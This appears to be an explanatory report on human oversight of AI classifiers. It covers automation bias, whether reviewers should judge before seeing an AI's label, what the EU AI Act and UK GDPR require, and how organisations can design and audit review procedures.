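Order again made little difference when people confirmed or changed the AI's rating. In the judge-first group, 21.1% of people accepted at least one wrong rating, compared with 24.2% in the other group. About 30% in each group got all three of these cases right. The true difference in acceptance could be from about 13 percentage points in favour of judging first to 7 against it, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

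Agudo and colleagues recommend that people judge before seeing the AI's label and that a third party settle disagreements with the AI, much like the tie-breaker procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated. Agudo and colleagues' results support judging first only if the procedure uses that first judgment, because most of the benefit of judging without the AI is lost when only the final answer is kept.

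The experiments imitate RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see its rating first and change it only 3.2% of the time. This doesn't show that they rely on the system more than the experiments' participants did, because the figures aren't comparable. The experiments counted acceptance of ratings that contradicted the evidence, whereas officials may agree with many ratings because they would have given the same ones.

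### How less overreliance can mean less accuracy

Judging before seeing the label can make people less accurate overall, even when it works as intended and makes them less likely to adopt wrong labels. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, a classifier is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that when a label contradicts the answer they would give alone, people who see the label first adopt it 70% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. For people who answer first, these rates are 40% and 20%. Judging first therefore halves the rate at which people give up a right answer for a wrong label. The table shows the results over 10,000 cases.

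| | Label-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost to a wrong label | 140 | 70 |
| Right labels rejected | 855 | 1,710 |
| Person and classifier both wrong | 150 | 150 |
| Final answers right | 8,855 (88.6%) | 8,070 (80.7%) |

Judging first prevents 70 mistakes and causes 855. The classifier is wrong in only 500 cases, so there is little overreliance to prevent, but the person alone would be wrong in 2,850 of the cases the classifier gets right. In this example, judging first would be better only if accepting a wrong label did more than 12 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

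More generally, let h and a be the accuracies of the person and the classifier. Let Δr be the drop in the share of right labels that people adopt when they judge first, and Δq the drop for wrong labels. Judging first raises accuracy if

(h / (1 − h)) × Δq > (a / (1 − a)) × Δr.

With the rates in the example (Δr = 0.3 and Δq = 0.2), judging first helps only if the person's odds of being right are at least 1.5 times the classifier's. Someone who is right 80% of the time would do slightly better by judging before seeing the label of a 70% accurate classifier. With a 95% accurate classifier, they would need to be right almost 97% of the time to benefit. If judging first reduced only the adoption of wrong labels (Δr = 0), it would help at any level of accuracy.

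Changes to a procedure often don't have such a selective effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), different ways of presenting advice from a 75% accurate AI changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements with or without an AI's recommendations. The assisted reviewers also gained more by accepting right recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones.

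### A language model as first or second opinion

With more capable AI systems, the second opinion can be a discussion of the whole case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in 70 doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI, a version of the language model GPT-4 with special instructions, listed possible diagnoses and next steps rather than giving a bare label. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors gave the AI the case and read its analysis before answering. In the other group, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary medical references, and then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI set out where its analysis and the doctor's agreed and differed, and briefly critiqued each diagnosis. This comparison was automatic for doctors who answered first and optional for the AI-first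 group. Doctors in both groups could also question the AI before giving their final answers.

Two doctors graded the answers without knowing where each came from. The doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis averaged 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. The AI-first group averaged 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

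On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The calculation above would predict this result when the AI is better than the person. The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because this was one of several comparisons and the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors, rather than individual doctors, to an order.

The AI's own answers also depended on the order. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers, but those answers apparently influenced it. When a language model has read the doctor's answer, its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. A classifier that receives only an image can't be influenced this way.

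Doctors who went first may therefore have scored lower on diagnoses and next steps either because they kept to their own answers or because the AI's advice was less independent of those answers. A study could test these explanations separately by having the AI analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answer, then showing its analysis only after the doctor has answered.

Doctors who went first did use the advice. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The procedure required them to explicitly keep or revise their answers, and the AI's critique gave them reasons to reconsider, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to go back through 33 findings on their own initiative. Going first took slightly longer (688 seconds per case versus 631), but the difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant when the researchers excluded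 six doctors who had not followed the instructions, but all six were in the group that answered first, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Warnings and errors that outlast the label

Another way to reduce a label's influence is to warn people that it may be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. For the first 60 samples, an AI's label appeared above the image. The label was wrong on all ten samples with one mixture of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right on the rest. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI.

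In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the second, some of the 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and the rest did not. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

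| | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no information | 29% | 19% |
| Students, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Students, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Online participants, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Online participants, general warning | 17% | 14% |

People kept making some of the classifier's mistakes after they stopped seeing its labels. Judging first would not prevent either this or the drift that Glickman and Sharot found.

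The general warning roughly halved errors both while participants had the AI and afterwards. The evidence about wording is weaker. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the two groups of students who received these messages did not differ reliably. The only reliable difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, in the second half of the samples with the AI. After the AI was removed, the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance.

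The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that never had the AI's help. People who had the AI's help made more errors than this group, even when they had read the warning. A warning can therefore reduce the harm from a systematic fault without removing it. The students without information estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but still followed more of its wrong labels than the others did. Knowing how often the AI erred was not enough for them to avoid these labels, because they also needed to recognise which samples it got wrong.

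The warnings did not make the students noticeably less accurate on samples with correct labels. But the students were right on at least 93% of those samples whatever they had read, and the task was easy enough to do without help, so ignoring the AI would have reduced their accuracy very little. On a task where people needed the AI, a warning could also lead them to reject correct labels, which would lower their accuracy in the same way as in the calculation for judging first.

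### Why the results differ

Differences in classifier accuracy explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. Agudo and colleagues' AI was wrong in a third of cases, and their main analyses concern those cases, where any influence it had was harmful. The veterinary AI was right on 94% of findings, and the language model scored higher than unaided doctors. Results will tend to favour judging first when an experiment reports only what happens after wrong labels, and seeing the label first when it reports overall accuracy with a good classifier.

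Difficulty matters because a label has more influence on an uncertain judgment. Whether the veterinary radiologists judged before or after seeing the label made little difference on findings that experts agree about. In the experiments about defendants, the clear witness statements probably made participants less likely to accept the wrong ratings outright. Both results could change with harder material.

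Expertise can have a similar effect. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how well readers interpreted brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers found 69% of aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though that fall could be chance. Very experienced readers found 94% of aneurysms alone and 97% with the AI. If the label barely changes people's answers, seeing it before or after they judge can make less difference. Experts may also be more reluctant to reconsider a judgment they have already made, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have been, so results from studies of the public may not apply to them.

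Many of the experiments also had too few wrong labels to measure overreliance well. Suppose judging first lowers the share of people who accept a wrong label from 30% to 20%. If each person sees one wrong label, an experiment needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agudo and colleagues' first experiment had about 75 in each group. Showing each person more wrong labels helps, but an extra label for the same person adds less information than a label for a new person, because someone who accepts one wrong label is more likely to accept the next. Adding wrong labels also makes the classifier less accurate and gives participants more chances to notice its mistakes, so they may become more cautious than they would be with a classifier an organisation uses.

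## Designing human review so that the person's judgment counts

Reviewers can judge an item before or after they see the classifier's label, and experiments don't show that one order is always better. The right choice also depends on what an organisation wants the reviewer to do. A hospital may want the highest average accuracy, while a border agency may care most about catching the few impostors that its classifier misses. Laws on human oversight leave most of this choice to the organisation.

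### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, policing and medical devices. The current text of its human oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

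Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is weak protection by itself. Some of Vicente and Matute's students followed many wrong labels even though they had a fairly good idea of the AI's error rate. Vicente and Matute also note that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face filmed in the street. An organisation may act on an identification only after at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover an examiner who checks whether a traveller matches a passport photograph, because the Act does not count one-to-one verification as remote identification.

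The benefit of a second person depends on what "separately" means. Recital 73 of the Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that one of the two can be the person operating the system. Suppose each of them would confirm a wrong identification 20% of the time. If they decide independently, both will confirm it 4% of the time. If the second person sees the first person's answer and always goes along with it, the figure stays at 20%. But if each person independently confirms 90% of correct identifications, both will confirm only 81% of them.

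These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

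The UK uses human involvement to decide which automated decisions need extra safeguards. The country's main data protection law, the UK GDPR, is the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under its Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must inform the person affected and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates these rules to 5 February 2026. The UK's law-enforcement provisions, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply the same test when someone reconsiders an automated decision.

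The law does not define "meaningful", although it requires organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls for a trained reviewer who considers the relevant data and has the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must look at every decision before it takes effect, not just spot-check, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation on this draft closed on 29 May 2026, with final guidance due that summer and a statutory code not expected to take effect until 2027.

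Neither the AI Act nor the UK test settles whether the person should judge before seeing the label. Article 14 requires that people can override an output, which they can do whether they judge the item before or after seeing the label. The ICO's rule on timing concerns when the decision takes effect, not when the label appears. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, the label comes first, since a recruiter goes through an AI tool's scores along with candidates' answers and CVs before deciding.

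### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people for a task that evidence suggests people cannot do well. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show beforehand that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

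The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. In one case study, however, a manager trained to review every score concentrated on candidates the tool had marked green and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. An employer who wrongly believes that a person made the decision has no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, so a nominal reviewer can leave candidates worse off than if the decision were openly automated.

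One reply to Green is that poor oversight may result from poor design. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, asking a second person to settle disagreements was more accurate than asking the first person to reconsider, though the people and the classifiers were the same. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* also recommends better design. It mainly warns that people overrule systems more accurate than themselves, but it argues against removing people because they could still contribute. It suggests that a system show its confidence as low, medium or high, tell users where it tends to fail, and refer cases to a person mainly when that person is likely to do better.

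This reply addresses Green's first objection better than his second. Better design can help a reviewer notice that a classifier has mistaken one face for another, but it cannot fix a system that measures the wrong thing, such as one that uses past arrests to represent crime. A reviewer who applied the same standard would find nothing wrong with that system's output. Green and his critics could still agree on a good deal, because his proposal allows human oversight that is supported by evidence, and better designs are one way to produce that evidence.

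### Hiding the label

A review procedure could hide the label until the person has judged the item, so that a wrong label cannot influence that judgment. Agudo and colleagues' experiments provide fairly good evidence for this benefit. The evidence that hiding the label improves *final* judgments is much weaker, and hiding it can lower accuracy if the classifier is much better than the person.

Removing the label from the screen may not be enough to hide it. In an ICO example, a human resources manager decides whether to warn employees whom an automated clocking-in system has flagged as repeatedly late. The manager knows the label before opening the file, because only flagged employees come up for review. The order of a list or a pre-filled form can also reveal the label. An organisation can mix in cases that the classifier did not flag, but reviewing them takes time. Adding one unflagged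 case for each flagged case doubles the reviewers' work.

The person should also have information that the classifier lacks. The ICO gave this advice, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In the ICO's recruitment example, the AI considers years of experience while the reviewer assesses skills that an application form cannot capture. Patient histories similarly helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Extra information also makes the person and the classifier less likely to make the same mistakes.

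### Recording the judgment and confidence

The person then records an answer and a confidence rating, which nobody can overwrite. Without this record, an organisation cannot estimate how often the person and the classifier make the same errors.

This step takes only a few seconds, but the number-averaging experiments suggest that committing to an answer makes people less responsive to whatever they see next. The record also makes switching visible, which discouraged Almog's freelancers from accepting good corrections. An organisation could reduce this second problem by giving individual records to an auditor instead of the managers who decide on pay and promotion.

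Confidence ratings help to sort cases, but they are not reliable enough to settle them. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, many "definitely" answers were wrong. An auditor can compare each reviewer's ratings with known answers to find out how often that person is right when they answer "definitely".

### A precedent in forensic science

Forensic scientists already use a similar procedure, called sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner documents the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can revise the notes afterward, but the original notes remain on file.

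The case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, shows why the order of review matters. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an automated search returned his prints among the possible matches for a print on a bag of detonators. FBI examiners wrongly identified him as its source, and colleagues who knew of that conclusion confirmed it. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, seeing features in the unclear print from the bag because they had seen them in Mayfield's prints. The FBI then required its examiners to document the print from a scene before comparing it with a known person's.

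*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison* (Ulery et al., 2015) measured how often examiners change such notes. The 170 examiners added or deleted features in about 90% of the cases in which they declared that two prints came from the same person. Some of these changes were probably legitimate, since a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one. The study shows that the reference print affects how examiners read the trace and that records can reveal this, but it does not show that documenting the trace first prevents wrong identifications.

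A fingerprint examiner needs the reference print as evidence, but a classifier's label is another opinion about evidence the reviewer already has. The reviewer can therefore give a full answer before seeing the label. The forensic rule also suggests a lighter alternative, in which reviewers first write down what they notice about an item but don't commit to a verdict. This might preserve their independent observations, but researchers would have to test it against a recorded verdict.

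### Revealing the label and asking for a reason

The person then sees the label and can use it to correct their own mistakes, though a wrong label can also mislead them. There is strong evidence that people become more accurate after seeing the label, including the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues. The label should come with a statement of the classifier's accuracy, which helped people considerably in the hotel-review experiment.

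If the label differs from the person's first judgment, the person explains their final judgment in a sentence. This is meant to keep people from dismissing labels out of habit, as the veterinary radiologists who answered first may have done. In the example of 10,000 cases, where the person is right 85% of the time and the classifier 95%, the label differs from the first judgment in 1,850 cases. At 30 seconds each, the explanations would take about 15 hours.

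It is unclear whether having reviewers explain their decisions improves those decisions, and requiring an explanation only when they overrule the classifier could backfire. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a similar imbalance with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that they believed an AI had extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Some also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

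The extra work made people accept more of the wrong figures, but it also made them reject fewer of the right ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. The extra work therefore mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. That can be useful when the classifier is very accurate, but not when the person's job is to catch its mistakes. Typing a number is different from giving a reason, but a form that requires reasons only for overruling a label would probably have the same effect. Asking for a reason whenever the person's judgment and the label differ, whether or not the person switches, would avoid the imbalance.

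Beck and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, but four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, so distrust was usually the right response. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same distrust could cause more mistakes than it prevents. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Neither did starting with three wrong figures, so showing new reviewers a few mistakes may not be enough to make them vigilant.

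### Sending cases to a fresh reviewer

Some cases then go to a second reviewer who has seen neither the label nor the first judgment. This should help with mismatches, because the second reviewer has no earlier answer to defend. In the example, sending every mismatch to a second reviewer adds 1,850 judgments.

If everyone's errors were independent, a second reviewer as accurate as the first would leave about 350 of the 10,000 final answers wrong. If the second reviewer instead sided with right and wrong labels as often as tie-breakers did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, about 710 would be wrong. That is fewer errors than when the first person reconsiders, but more than the 500 the classifier makes alone. The second reviewer would also correct only 200 of the classifier's 500 mistakes, compared with 340 for reviewers who reconsider their own answers at the rates in the ten datasets.

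Berger and colleagues only simulated the second review, and a real second reviewer might behave differently if they knew a case was disputed. Mixing in cases where the first reviewer and the classifier agreed would hide which cases were disputed.

Cases on which the person and the classifier agree also need attention because some of them are shared errors. The best ones to send to a second reviewer are probably those in which the first person had little confidence. In the earlier version of the example with 2,500 hard pairs of faces, the person is right on 40% of the hard pairs and the classifier on 80%. They agree on 8,600 of the 10,000 pairs, but all 300 shared errors are among the 1,100 hard pairs on which they agree. If low confidence identified the hard pairs perfectly, reviewing only those 1,100 would cover every shared error.

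However, a second reviewer of the same ability would correctly dispute only 120 of the 300 errors, and would wrongly dispute 480 (660 × 8 / 11) of the 800 right answers. Another opinion of the same quality is of little use on such cases, which need a specialist or better evidence, such as a new photograph.

### Measuring whether the review works

The basic measure of oversight is how often people keep or change their answer when the classifier's label differs from it, counted separately for right and wrong labels. The table applies the rates from the ten datasets, where people adopted 34% of right labels and rejected 80% of wrong ones, to the 10,000 cases. It assumes that people's errors are independent of the classifier's.

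| Source of error | Cases | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Person and classifier both wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Label right, person wrong | 1,425 | 940 |
| Label wrong, person right | 425 | 85 |
| Total | | 1,100 |

The person alone would make 1,500 errors and the classifier alone 500. With the label, the person makes fewer errors than they would alone, but still more than twice as many as the classifier. An audit of only the classifier's mistakes would miss these extra errors, because it would show only that the person corrected 340 of the 500, or 68%. To match the classifier's accuracy while still keeping 80% of their right answers when the label is wrong, the person would have to adopt about 76% of the right labels instead of 34%.

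An organisation can calculate these rates only for cases whose correct answers it eventually learns. Even then, the most interesting cases, in which the reviewer's first judgment was right and the label was wrong, are rare. A reviewer who handles 200 cases will see only eight or nine of them.

An organisation can plant errors to get more wrong labels for measuring how often a reviewer catches them. It takes old cases with known answers, attaches wrong labels and mixes them into the normal work, making sure that nobody acts on the results. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error on that catch rate is about 8 percentage points. With 20 planted errors and the same catch rate, it is about 18 points.

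A test with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes if it includes only errors that are easy to spot. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of figures with spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the rules for counting emissions to recognise. The test should also include correct labels that look wrong, since a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting anything odd. In one table in the experiment, the AI's figure was technically correct, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

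Planted errors can show how people respond to wrong labels, but not how many shared errors occur in normal work. To estimate that, the organisation can send a random sample of matches to a fresh reviewer who does not know the earlier answers. Disagreement alone is a poor measure of error here because most of the disputed answers will be right. In the example with independent errors, about 5 of every 500 matches have a wrong answer. A second reviewer who is right 85% of the time will dispute about 4 of them, along with about 74 right answers. Someone with better information has to settle these 78 disputes before the organisation can count the errors. Any error that the second reviewer repeats will go undisputed, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

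The organisation can also use the first judgments to check whether reviewers are drifting towards the classifier's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. If reviewers start to answer "fake" more often before seeing the label, the organisation can check whether the mix of images has changed. Giving the same kind of test items to reviewers who have never worked with the classifier would help to distinguish drift from a real change in the images.

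### Why override and agreement rates show little

Excellent and very poor review can produce the same override rate, which is how often people overrule a classifier. The rate is an attractive measure because organisations can calculate it without knowing any correct answers. The table compares five ways the person in the 10,000-case example could respond.

| What the reviewer does | Labels overruled | Final agreement with the classifier | Errors |
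|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 100% | 500 |
| Overrules only the wrong labels that contradicted them | 425 | 95.75% | 75 |
| Overrules 425 labels at random | 425 | 95.75% | about 880 |
| Revises as people did in the ten datasets | about 1,280 | 87.2% | about 1,100 |
| Always keeps the first judgment | 1,850 | 81.5% | 1,500 |

The best reviewer in the table and the one who overrules labels at random have the same override and agreement rates, but the random one makes almost twelve times as many errors. Reviewers who override often may be alert to the classifier's mistakes or too reluctant to accept its corrections. A reviewer who usually agrees may be accepting labels without looking, or may know that the classifier is usually right.

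The same uncertainty applies in Catalonia, where officials rarely change RisCanvi's ratings of prisoners. To find out what this low override rate means, an auditor could have officials assess a sample of prisoners before seeing the ratings, then compare these assessments, the ratings and the final decisions with what the prisoners did after release.
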